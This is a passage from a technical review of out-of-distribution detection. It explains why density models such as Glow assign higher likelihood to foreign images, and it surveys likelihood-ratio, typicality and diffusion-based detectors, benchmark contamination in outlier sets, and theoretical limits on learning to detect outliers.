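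| Training data | Held-out images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

In both cases the foreign images have the higher density. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the gap is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits over 3,072 dimensions, so a typical house number has about $10^{994}$ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

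PixelCNN and a VAE gave the same ordering, and averaging five Glow models did not change it. Glow models trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet also gave house numbers a higher density than images from their own datasets. A Glow trained on house numbers, however, gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density than house numbers. The CIFAR-10 model gave its highest density to images of a single flat colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

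Choi and colleagues found the same problem independently. Their Glow model had an AUROC of 0.075 for detecting house numbers, far worse than guessing. At that AUROC, a threshold that flags the least likely 5% of CIFAR-10 photographs can catch at most 8% of house numbers. A CIFAR-10 classifier behind this filter would misclassify every house number that got through. Flagging the most likely images instead would catch most house numbers but accept random noise, which has a very low density.

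Nalisnick and colleagues traced much of the effect to differences in pixel variance. Suppose a model has learned a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation of 10, and foreign data have the same mean but a standard deviation of 5. The term $-(x-\mu)^2/200$ in the log density averages −0.5 for the model's own data and −0.125 for the foreign data. The foreign data have a higher average log density because they are closer to the mean. Images of house numbers have nearly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs, but their variance is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel.

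This explanation predicts that greying an image, which moves its pixels toward the middle value, raises its density, and it did. But the derivation is a local approximation and covers only flows whose volume term is the same for every image.

Density still detects outliers in some data. Choi and colleagues trained a VAE on ordinary credit-card payments, and its approximate density detected fraud with an AUROC of 0.946. A classifier trained on labelled frauds reached 0.991.

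### Where samples from a Gaussian lie

A region's probability depends on its volume as well as its density, so a region of high density can have low probability. In a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian, each coordinate is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the origin, and the log density at $x$ is lower by $\lVert x\rVert^2/2$. But a sample's squared distance from the origin averages 1,000, the number of dimensions, so samples lie about $\sqrt{1000}$, or 31.6, from the origin, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The log density there is about 500 nats (units of natural logarithm) lower than at the origin, which means the density is lower by a factor of about $10^{217}$.

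Samples end up at that distance because the space there has far more volume. The volume of a thin shell of radius $r$ is proportional to $r^{999}$. Between radii of 15.8 and 31.6, the density falls by a factor of $10^{163}$, but the volume of the shell grows by a factor of $10^{301}$. Fewer than one sample in $10^{20}$ lies within a distance of 25 from the origin.

The same thing happens with plain probabilities. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, even though that sequence is extremely unlikely to occur.

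The region where nearly all samples fall is the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspected that house numbers are like the origin in this example, since a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything resembling one. Their test flags inputs whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. For a batch of $M$ inputs, it computes

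$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M -\log p(x_m)\;-\;\hat H\right|$$

where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training set. To set the threshold, the program draws many random batches of the same size from held-out data, computes $\hat\epsilon$ for each, and takes the 99th percentile.

For a single input $x$ and the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, $\hat\epsilon$ is $\tfrac12\,|1000-\lVert x\rVert^2|$, and the threshold is about 58. The test rejects the origin, where $\hat\epsilon$ is 500, and accepts inputs whose distance from the origin is between 29.7 and 33.4.

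For images, the test had to be run on batches. The table shows the share of foreign batches it flagged. It also flagged 1% to 5% of ordinary batches. NotMNIST contains letters in many typefaces.

| Model and training data | Foreign data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
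| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Larger batches help because averaging reduces the ordinary variation between images. But every input in these batches was foreign, and a hospital deciding whether to trust a diagnosis cannot wait for ten foreign images in a row.

The problem is more serious in the last row, where the letters and the clothes have nearly the same distribution of densities under PixelCNN, so no threshold on density can separate them. With a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 photographs had an average density closer to the training average than held-out faces did.

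Choi and colleagues trained five models and scored each input by the mean of its five log densities minus their variance, a score called WAIC. They did not expect it to work, because in a Gaussian example the score is still highest at the origin. Yet it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 1.00. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the result. For models trained on clothes and tested on digits, Choi and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.766, but *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reported 0.221 for WAIC with a different kind of model.

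### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

Imperfect models could explain all these failures, but Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect model would not be enough to detect anomalies, because density depends on how the data are represented.

Blood readings with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 show why. The density at 100 is 90 times the density at 130, so 130 looks like the outlier. Now record each patient's percentile instead, using $u = F(x)$, where $F(x)$ is the share of patients with readings below $x$. A reading of 100 becomes 0.5 and one of 130 becomes 0.99865. This loses no information, since anyone can convert the percentile back. But a change of variable divides the density by the amount of local stretching, which here is the slope of $F$, and that slope is $p(x)$ itself:

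$$p_U(u) = \frac{p(x)}{F'(x)} = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)} = 1$$

Every percentile is equally dense, so a density threshold can't separate 130 from 100. The typicality test can't either, because every point has exactly the average log density. A similar transformation exists in any number of dimensions.

Le Lan and Dinh also prove that a change of coordinates can give the points almost any densities, including densities that reverse their original ranking. With two or more variables, a transformation can swap the densities of an inlier and an outlier without changing the overall distribution.

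They illustrate the problem with an image in which nearly all the pixels are shades of black and about one in a thousand is white. (The paper prints the share of white pixels as $1001^{-3}$, but the argument requires 1/1001.) The black pixels are spread over a region of colour space 1,000 times larger than the region the white pixels occupy, so the two have equal density. A few pixels of a single dark grey have a tenth of that density. A density test flags the grey pixels and accepts the white ones, although most people would pick out the white.

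One objection is that image files store whole numbers, so each possible image has a probability that reversible relabelling cannot change. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their proof does not carry over directly to discrete data, though they note that the choice of categories can have a similar effect. Their argument shows that "low density" is meaningless unless the choice of coordinates is justified. It doesn't explain why Glow, working with ordinary pixels, assigns higher density to images of house numbers than to the images it was trained on.

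The ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor, which cancels. But using a ratio requires choosing the second density, which describes where outliers come from. Using an ordinary density threshold, like Smyth's rule for unknown faults, amounts to choosing a flat one, but a density that is flat over blood readings is not flat once the readings are converted to percentiles.

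### Ratios against a background

Ren and colleagues needed a detector for a program that identifies bacteria from fragments of DNA. They cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that nobody has identified yet. They trained a density model on ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on sixty discovered after 2016. The AUROC was only 0.626. The density depended heavily on the share of a fragment's letters that were G or C, which can be similar in unrelated bacteria. In models trained on images of clothes, the density depended on how much of the image was black background.

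They therefore trained a second model, $p_0$, on copies of the training data in which they had randomly replaced some of the letters or pixels, typically 10% to 20%. This destroys detailed patterns but roughly preserves general properties. The score is

$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_0(x)$$

and a low value suggests an outlier. Suppose the log density of each picture is the sum of a part for the background and a part for the object.

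| | Background, both models | Object, main model | Object, background model | Total, main model | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a shirt | −300 | −50 | −90 | −350 | 40 |
| Handwritten digit | −100 | −80 | −85 | −180 | 5 |

The digit has the higher density because its large black background is easy to predict. The subtraction removes the background's contribution and leaves how much better the main model predicts the object than the other model does. This difference is larger for the shirt.

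The ratio raised the AUROC for digits from 0.089 to 0.994 with models trained on clothes, and for house numbers from 0.095 to about 0.93 with models trained on CIFAR-10. On bacteria, it raised the AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755, even though Ren and colleagues had tuned the method on other bacteria, discovered between 2011 and 2016. The new bacteria are often close relatives of the known ones, and the ratio worked better on more distant relatives.

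Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attributed the high density of foreign images to their simplicity. They took images of random noise, which have a very low density, and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks. The density rose at every step until each image was a single colour. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between density and the size of the compressed image file was below −0.9.

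Their correction subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$, also in bits per dimension:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

A high score suggests an outlier. The score is again a ratio, with a general-purpose file compressor as the background model. An image that compresses to $L$ bits in total effectively has probability $2^{-L}$ under the compressor, so the score is high when the compressor assigns the image a higher probability than the trained model does.

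For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 on house numbers, but only from 0.582 to 0.736 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result overstates how well the method detects a different dataset, because Serrà and colleagues used training images as the inliers. CIFAR-10 test images had an AUROC of 0.618 against those same inliers, so part of the score reflects whether the model had seen an image in training. With PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 after correction was 0.535, barely above chance.

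The two repairs can also fail on cases that plain density handles well. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares them on a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST.

| Foreign data | Density | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| LSUN photographs of scenes | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
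| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

Noise has a low density, but it also compresses badly, so subtracting compressed size from the outlier score can cancel the evidence that noise is an outlier. Choosing a background model means guessing what outliers look like, and a user who doesn't know which outliers to expect can't tell which guess is right.

### What the models learn instead

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the cause in the structure of the flows. Glow consists of coupling layers, each of which leaves half of the values unchanged and uses them to compute a shift and a scale for the other half. A large scale raises the volume term, but it also magnifies any error in the shift, which pushes $f(x)$ away from the dense centre of the normal distribution. So an image gets a high density if its pixels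 are easy to predict from their neighbours.

Nearby pixels resemble each other in almost all photographs. A flow can learn this pattern from CIFAR-10, and the pattern fits smooth, blurry house numbers even better. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows learn such local correlations more than the content of the images. Changing the coupling layers, or training the flow on features from a classifier instead of pixels, improved detection. But PixelCNN and VAEs also assign higher likelihood to house numbers, and they have no coupling layers, so these layers can't be the whole cause.

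*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari et al., 2024) gives an account that covers more kinds of model. It uses the local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which data can vary around a point. Suppose a model of ten variables puts all but a millionth of its probability in a cluster with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The last millionth goes to a distant cluster with a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.01 in the other eight. Narrowing eight directions by a factor of 100 multiplies the density by $10^{16}$, so the centre of the distant cluster is $10^{10}$ times as dense as the centre of the first, even though only one sample in a million comes from the distant cluster.

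Simple images would be like the small cluster, because they vary in fewer ways. Kamkari and colleagues therefore estimate both the density and the intrinsic dimension from the trained model, and treat an input as in-distribution only if both are high. This explains how a model can assign a higher density to images of house numbers than to its training images, yet never generate a house number. It also suggests why file size helped Serrà and colleagues, since images that vary in few ways tend to compress well.

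### A limit on every score

The 1,000-dimensional Gaussian also shows that any single score must miss some differences from the training data. The point whose first coordinate is 31.6 and whose other 999 are zero is at the typical distance from the origin, so it gets a perfect score on the typicality test, although the probability that a sample has even one coordinate that large is less than $10^{-200}$. Replacing each ordinary sample with a point that has the sample's length as its first coordinate and zeros elsewhere produces a very different distribution, but the scores have exactly the same distribution as before.

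The 2021 result by Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath, which Jaziri and colleagues extended, rests on the same idea. Moving probability between inputs that share a score doesn't change how often that score occurs. A test based on the score therefore flags inputs from the altered distribution exactly as often as ordinary data, however good the density model is. This means a score can be good only against particular alternatives, which someone has to specify.

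Zhang and colleagues blame the models for failing to flag house numbers. If the process behind CIFAR-10 never produces a house number, the true density there is zero and a perfect model would flag them all. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding the slightest random noise to the photographs makes the density positive everywhere. But with noise that slight, the true density in pixel coordinates would still be far lower at any image unlike every possible CIFAR-10 photograph. Zhang and colleagues therefore seem to have the better case on house numbers, if everyone agrees to measure density in pixel coordinates.

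### Diffusion-based detectors in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work of this kind uses diffusion models, which learn to remove different amounts of noise from images. A typical detector adds noise to a new input, has the model remove it, and measures how much the result differs from the original. A model trained on butterflies should restore butterflies well and other images badly. Other detectors hide part of the image and measure how well the model fills it in.

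DISC, a detector by Jaziri and colleagues, keeps several measurements from several noise levels instead of combining them into one score. With a model trained on butterflies, a measure of structural similarity separated flipped and partly blacked-out pictures from normal ones, while a measure of perceptual similarity was more sensitive to CIFAR images. DISC matched or beat leading methods on images and tabular data, and could also distinguish kinds of shift. Single scores do this poorly; in the group's tests on CIFAR-10 models, several standard detectors gave heavily overlapping scores to butterflies, digits and altered CIFAR images.

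Using several measurements reduces the problem that Zhang and colleagues identified but doesn't eliminate it, because the same construction works whenever different inputs have the same value on every measurement. In their 2025 critique of OOD detection, Li and colleagues conclude that diffusion models and flows are both poorly suited to detecting OOD inputs in a principled way.

A detector based on pixels can also flag changes that barely affect the predictor and miss ones that affect it a lot. Jaziri and colleagues point out that a few added black pixels are an obvious anomaly in the image but hardly change a network's features or its answer. An adversarial image, altered slightly to cause an error, has almost the same pixels as a normal one but produces very different features and often a wrong answer.

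## 2021 to 2026: what benchmarks count as out-of-distribution

A detector's AUROC depends on which outliers people choose for the test. The Vendi Novelty Score, for example, did much better on iNaturalist than on SSB-Hard with the same ImageNet networks.

OpenOOD standardizes these choices. It also sorts the outlier datasets for each training set into near-OOD, which resemble the training data in some way, and far-OOD, which are more distinct. Lee and Kang list the groups in version 1.5.

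| Training data | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | SSB-Hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, Textures, Places365 |

Even with fixed datasets, the score depends on how researchers average the results. The CIFAR-100 benchmark has two near datasets and four far ones, so averaging the two group means gives each near dataset more weight than averaging all six datasets directly. Lee and Kang found that switching between these averages moves CIFAR-100 results by more than 0.01, while the Vendi Novelty Score beat the plain $k$-th neighbour distance on that benchmark by only 0.006.

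### ImageNet objects in the outlier sets

An image usually counts as out-of-distribution for an ImageNet classifier if it contains no object from the 1,000 training classes, even in the background. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of the popular outlier sets and found that most sets include many images that do contain such objects.

Some images in out-of-distribution test sets belong to a category that overlaps with a training class. For example, Places, a collection of scenes, has a "hayfield" category, and hay is an ImageNet class. Other images belong to a category that doesn't overlap with a training class but happen to include an object that does. Images in the "striped" category of Textures often show a zebra, which is an ImageNet class.

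This contamination limits the AUROC of even a perfect detector. Such a detector ranks every genuine outlier above every ImageNet photograph and scores the contaminated images like ordinary ImageNet photographs. If the contaminated share is $c$, the detector's AUROC is $(1-c)+c/2$, because it ranks a contaminated image above an ordinary one only half the time.

| Outlier set | Images with ImageNet objects | AUROC of a perfect detector |
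|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.72 |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% | 0.79 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 0.99 |

OpenOOD still includes both SSB-Hard and Textures. The Vendi Novelty Score's 0.752 on SSB-Hard is low compared with 1 but close to the ceiling of 0.79. A detector can exceed that ceiling only by failing to recognise some of the ImageNet objects.

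Contamination can therefore make a worse network look better. One supposed outlier shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, in front of oranges. A Vision Transformer, a strong modern type of network, recognised the oranges with enough confidence to accept the image, which the benchmark counted as a mistake. A weaker network guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and so rejected the image, which the benchmark counted as correct. On Species, a collection of animals, plants and fungi, more than 85% of the supposed outliers that one strong detector accepted contained an ImageNet object.

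Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO, for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 categories, and they inspected every image themselves. Many detectors worked better than the contaminated sets had suggested, but performance varied widely between categories. The best detector they tested, the Mahalanobis distance on a Vision Transformer, wrongly accepted the following shares of images in some of the hardest categories.

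| Outlier category | Accepted | Training class it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | Sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | Barn spider |
| Donut | 84% | Bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | Burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69% | Carbonara |

A network can tell these animals apart when trained to do so. A similar one trained on ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection from which ImageNet's classes come, labelled 92% of the fur seals correctly. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose the 64 categories partly because they were difficult, and they say nobody can draw a random sample from everything a classifier might encounter. The average over NINCO therefore doesn't estimate how many outliers a detector would catch in use. They recommend publishing the result for each category so that readers can check the results for the outliers they expect to face.

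### New classes or a new source

Outlier sets often differ from the training data in more than their classes. If the training photographs come from one source and the outliers from another, a detector can separate them by style, framing or image quality (covariate shift) and still be scored as if it had detected new classes (semantic shift).

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove the second kind. They took their outliers from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way as ImageNet's, and spent 26 hours choosing and reviewing classes by hand. They dropped any class that was broader or narrower than a training class, such as "frozen dessert", which overlaps with "ice cream". They dropped all living things, because the category tree behind ImageNet classifies them inconsistently. They also dropped pairs that look the same in photographs, such as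 violas and violins. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

They then tested nine detectors on thirteen ImageNet networks. The table gives average AUROCs for some of the detectors. The ViM detector combines features with logits. In the last column, the inliers are sketches of objects from the training classes and the outliers are photographs from ImageNet-OOD.

| Detector | Photographs vs OpenImage-O | Photographs vs ImageNet-OOD | Sketches vs ImageNet-OOD |
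|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.399 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.307 |
| k-th neighbour in feature space | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 |

On OpenImage-O, ViM beats the maximum softmax probability by 0.043. On ImageNet-OOD it has no lead, and even the best of the nine detectors is ahead by only 0.009. Much of the apparent progress since 2016 may therefore have been in detecting a change of source. However, none of the thirteen networks was a Vision Transformer. Bitterwolf and colleagues got their best results with the Mahalanobis distance on that type of network, so the method's poor results here may not apply to newer networks.

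The last column shows full-spectrum evaluation, in which pictures of known classes count as in-distribution even after covariate shift. A detector has to accept a sketch of a known object and reject a photograph of an unknown one. Every detector in the table did worse than chance on this test, and the newer ones did worse than the oldest. The $k$-th neighbour distance was larger for the unknown object only 26% of the time. These results are failures if the classifier can classify sketches correctly. Otherwise, flagging sketches is useful, though not for finding new classes.

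Small changes have the same effect. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich that ViM had scored as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. The network still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence, but ViM now scored it as more familiar than only 62%.

They also ran detectors on untrained networks with random weights. Such a network has no training distribution, so a sensible detector should perform at chance. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to flag blurred photographs as outliers and to rate noisy ones as more familiar than clean ones. Some of their sensitivity to covariate shift therefore comes from the design of the network and the score, regardless of the training data.

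Using the largest logit as the score gave an AUROC of 0.805 on ImageNet-OOD, slightly above the 0.798 from the largest softmax probability. The two scores ranked the outliers almost identically. The largest logit did better because it ranked misclassified ImageNet photographs higher in familiarity than the softmax probability did. When Yang and colleagues counted every misclassified image as one that should be flagged, the softmax probability had the higher AUROC, 0.869 compared with 0.841.

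### No sharp line

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that OOD is a category with gradual boundaries, which makes it subject to the sorites paradox. In the paradox, taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, yet repeating this eventually leaves a single grain. Similarly, some images from new classes have nearly the same content as images from the training classes, so any line between the two is arbitrary.

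Covariate shift also has no clear point at which inputs become OOD. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives the example of photographs that become gradually brighter. At one level of brightening, a classifier's accuracy has dropped by about 13%, but it still gets more than 80% of the images right, so it is unclear whether those images should count as OOD. Under the strict definition they do, since even a 1% change in brightness produces a different distribution, but that definition would make nearly every image in practical use OOD.

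The training classes don't settle what counts as out-of-distribution either. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. If it has learned to tell animals from vehicles, a cat is an unusual-looking member of a known class, which is covariate shift, but if it has learned to recognise dogs, a cat is a new class. Even careful labelling involves such judgements. ImageNet's orangutan class carries the Latin name of the Bornean species, but Bitterwolf and colleagues counted Sumatran orangutans as in-distribution because the class is also called simply "orangutan".

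Long and colleagues use a scale instead of a single boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. Their benchmark groups test images by how much semantic shift and how much covariate shift they show, and adds generated images to cover more styles. Most detectors improved greatly as semantic shift increased. Some also flagged images with a lot of covariate shift, and one, GradNorm, depended less on semantic shift than the others. Researchers still have to choose how to measure shift, but the scale shows the degree of shift at which a detector starts to work, which can't be seen from a single average.

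### When detection is learnable

Would a better detector solve these problems, or are some of them unavoidable? Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, asked when any algorithm could learn to detect outliers from ordinary examples alone. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of later inputs are outliers. If a rule $h$ wrongly handles a share $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ of ordinary inputs and accepts a share $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ of outliers, its overall error is

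$$R_\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

The algorithm sees examples from the ordinary distribution, but it knows neither $\alpha$ nor the outlier distribution. Detection is learnable for a set of possible situations if, as the training set grows, some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error in all of them. Fang and colleagues prove that this requires

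$$\min_h R_\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)\min_h R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\min_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

for every value of $\alpha$ (strictly, the minimum may be a limit that no rule quite reaches). In words, a single rule must be able to do as well on both kinds of input as two separate rules could do on one kind each.

The condition fails when ordinary inputs and outliers overlap. Suppose ordinary blood readings average 100 and outliers average 120, both with a standard deviation of 10. Accepting everything makes no errors on ordinary readings, and flagging everything makes none on outliers, so the right-hand side is zero. But if half the readings are outliers, the best single rule flags readings above 110 and is wrong 16% of the time. If only 1% are outliers, the best cut-off rises to 133. The training data don't show which cut-off to use, or even whether the outliers are high or low.

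Fang and colleagues then consider cases where ordinary inputs and outliers never overlap. A perfect rule for separating them exists, but it can still be impossible to learn. They prove that standard neural networks can learn detection across all such cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels can take about $10^{7398}$ different values, so the theorem offers little assurance in practice.

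Fang and colleagues also have positive results. If there are only finitely many possible training distributions, detection is learnable exactly when each distribution has a single rule that is nearly the best both at accepting its inputs and at flagging every kind of outlier that might appear with them. Whether such rules exist depends on which outliers are considered possible. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector to work everywhere.

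### Why a gap in the data can hide an outlier

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that more flexible rules alone don't solve the problem. Even when a learner can use any rule and the number of examples it needs can depend on the situation, every learner has an expected error of at least $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in some situation without overlap.

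The proof compares two cases that the learner can't tell apart. In the first, ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outliers are somewhere else. In the second, there are no ordinary inputs in a tiny gap around some point $y$, and every outlier is exactly $y$.

1. The learner sees $M$ examples. If the gap has width $\varepsilon$, the chance that all $M$ examples from the first world miss it is at least $1-M\varepsilon$. With a narrow enough gap, the learner almost always sees the same data in both worlds and returns the same rule.
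2. Let $\lambda$ be the largest error the learner ever makes. In the second world, accepting $y$ with probability $p$ costs it an error of $\alpha p$, so $p$ can be at most $\lambda/\alpha$.
3. The gap could be anywhere. The learner must therefore be this reluctant to accept every point between 0 and 1.
4. In the first world, the same reluctance makes it flag at least a share $1-\lambda/\alpha$ of ordinary inputs. Its error there is at least $(1-\alpha)(1-\lambda/\alpha)$, which also can't exceed $\lambda$. Solving for $\lambda$ gives $\lambda\ge\alpha(1-\alpha)$.

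If 10% of inputs are outliers, no detector can be guaranteed an error below 9%, while accepting every input as an inlier gives an error of 10%. The argument also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when out-of-distribution detection is learnable.

The proof depends on outliers that can lie in arbitrarily small gaps between ordinary inputs. If every outlier is more than a known distance $\tau$ from all ordinary inputs, a detector can accept whatever lies within $\tau$ of a training example. This rule is close to the neighbour rules of Knorr and Ng, and it never accepts an outlier. It may flag ordinary inputs at first, but it flags fewer as training examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for outliers that can come closer, if one of the two densities can't change too abruptly.

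The number of examples the proof requires can grow quickly with the number of variables. For $n$ variables and ordinary inputs at most $R$ apart, the proof covers the data with up to $(2\sqrt{n}\,R/\tau)^n$ small cubes and requires an example in each cube that matters. If $R$ is ten times $\tau$, that is up to 800 cubes for two variables and about $10^{18}$ for ten. Real data usually fill far less of the space than this bound allows, which may be why detectors work in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that benchmarks have convenient properties of this sort, and point out that their theory considers the worst case, while nobody picks a benchmark to defeat a particular algorithm.

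### Unusual features and uncertain labels

How well the distance rule works depends on the space in which it measures distance. Most detectors use a classifier's feature space, which Li and colleagues argue is a mistake that a better score can't fix. Feature scores such as the Mahalanobis distance test whether an input's features are far from those of the training data. Logit scores such as the maximum softmax probability and energy test whether the input's label is uncertain, but neither kind of score tests whether the input came from a different distribution.

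The paper's simplest example is a network trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified these with 95% accuracy and was then shown pictures of dogs. Training had never required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The features mostly lacked the information needed to tell that dogs belonged to none of the three classes, though a person can see this easily.

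To measure how much information is missing in larger networks, Li and colleagues built an "oracle". They took the features of four ImageNet networks and trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet photographs from the outliers, although real detectors are not trained on the outliers they will be tested on. They then tested the oracle on new images from the same two sources. It still made many errors on difficult outlier sets such as ImageNet-OOD. Larger networks reduced the shortfall only slowly, and it was still above 0.05 in AUROC for a very large network pretrained on images from across the internet. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because the oracle has only flat boundaries and a classifier with curved ones might do better.

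The ordinary Mahalanobis distance did much worse than the oracle, so the features held useful information that the distance didn't use. Li and colleagues kept between 32 and 256 of the directions in which the combined ID and OOD features varied most, and measured the distance in those alone. Choosing the number of directions that worked best raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the right directions depend on the outliers. With one network, the 32 directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A distance that uses every direction includes many that are irrelevant to a given outlier, and there is no way to tell which from the training data.

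Logit scores fail in a different way. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure how to label them. These photographs are in-distribution, but when Li and colleagues compared them with ImageNet-OOD, logit scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Logit scores also miss outliers that the classifier labels confidently. Across 14 networks, the scores accepted more than 60% of outliers on average at a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet photographs.

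Some of their examples are less convincing. They report that logit scores do no better than chance on the "striped" category of Textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues often found zebras in that category, and a classifier is right to confidently label those images "zebra". In another test, a language model had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Logit scores accepted more than 95% of examples from a second dataset, SNLI. But SNLI has the same task and labels, so accepting its examples may be what a user wants.

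### Proposed repairs and a partial defence

Li and colleagues also tested common fixes. Adding a feature score to a logit score helped on some datasets and networks but not others, and it can't help when the features of inliers and outliers coincide. Outlier exposure improved detection on most tests of semantic shift, but it made the network more than 10% worse at classifying familiar objects under covariate shift in their tests.

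Ensembles can get worse at detecting outliers as training data accumulate, because they rely on uncertainty about which rule is right, and that uncertainty shrinks with more data. With unlimited data from the training distribution, an ideal measure of this uncertainty would fall to nearly zero, even though outliers would still exist. In a small experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew.

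Another fix is to add an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. The network then put bottles and cans in that class, because they resemble cups, but it was much worse at doing the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The extra class works if its examples represent the outliers the network will be given, but in a task like driving, each outlier may be different from the last.

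They recommend first deciding whether a system should handle a shift or detect it. For example, a hospital probably wants a classifier that handles images from a new scanner rather than a detector that rejects them all. For detection, they want methods that estimate the probability that an input came from another distribution.

Other work partly defends current detectors. The network trained on three classes is an extreme case, since a network trained on a thousand has to learn many more distinctions, some of which also separate new objects from known ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that feature scores on some networks pretrained with ImageNet-21K clearly beat the maximum softmax probability on NINCO, where contamination can't explain the result. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps. And if outliers are far from the data in feature space, Garov and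 Chaudhuri's theorem shows that a distance rule can succeed without using any information about where an input came from.

The comparison with the oracle is also a little unfair to the detectors, because the oracle had seen the outliers. Any method without that advantage depends on a guess about which differences matter. The methods that Li and colleagues recommend would also need a guess about what outliers look like, as Smyth's monitor did for unknown faults. The critique is strongest against the claim that a classifier's features or confidence can serve as a general test of where an input came from. It doesn't show that they are useless for detecting the outliers a particular user expects.

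### Recognising the dataset

If the best directions depend on the outliers, one option is to collect some outliers and learn the directions from them. Lee and Kang did this with a linear rule, which on CIFAR-100 mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. They ran the same test on 11 ImageNet networks, and the result was less extreme. The table compares both results with those of VarRatio, their score that has no settings.

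| What the detector learned from | ImageNet AUROC | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers (VarRatio) | 0.891 | 0.808 |
| Other images from the same outlier dataset | 0.989 | 0.945 |
| Other outlier datasets only | 0.917 | 0.747 |

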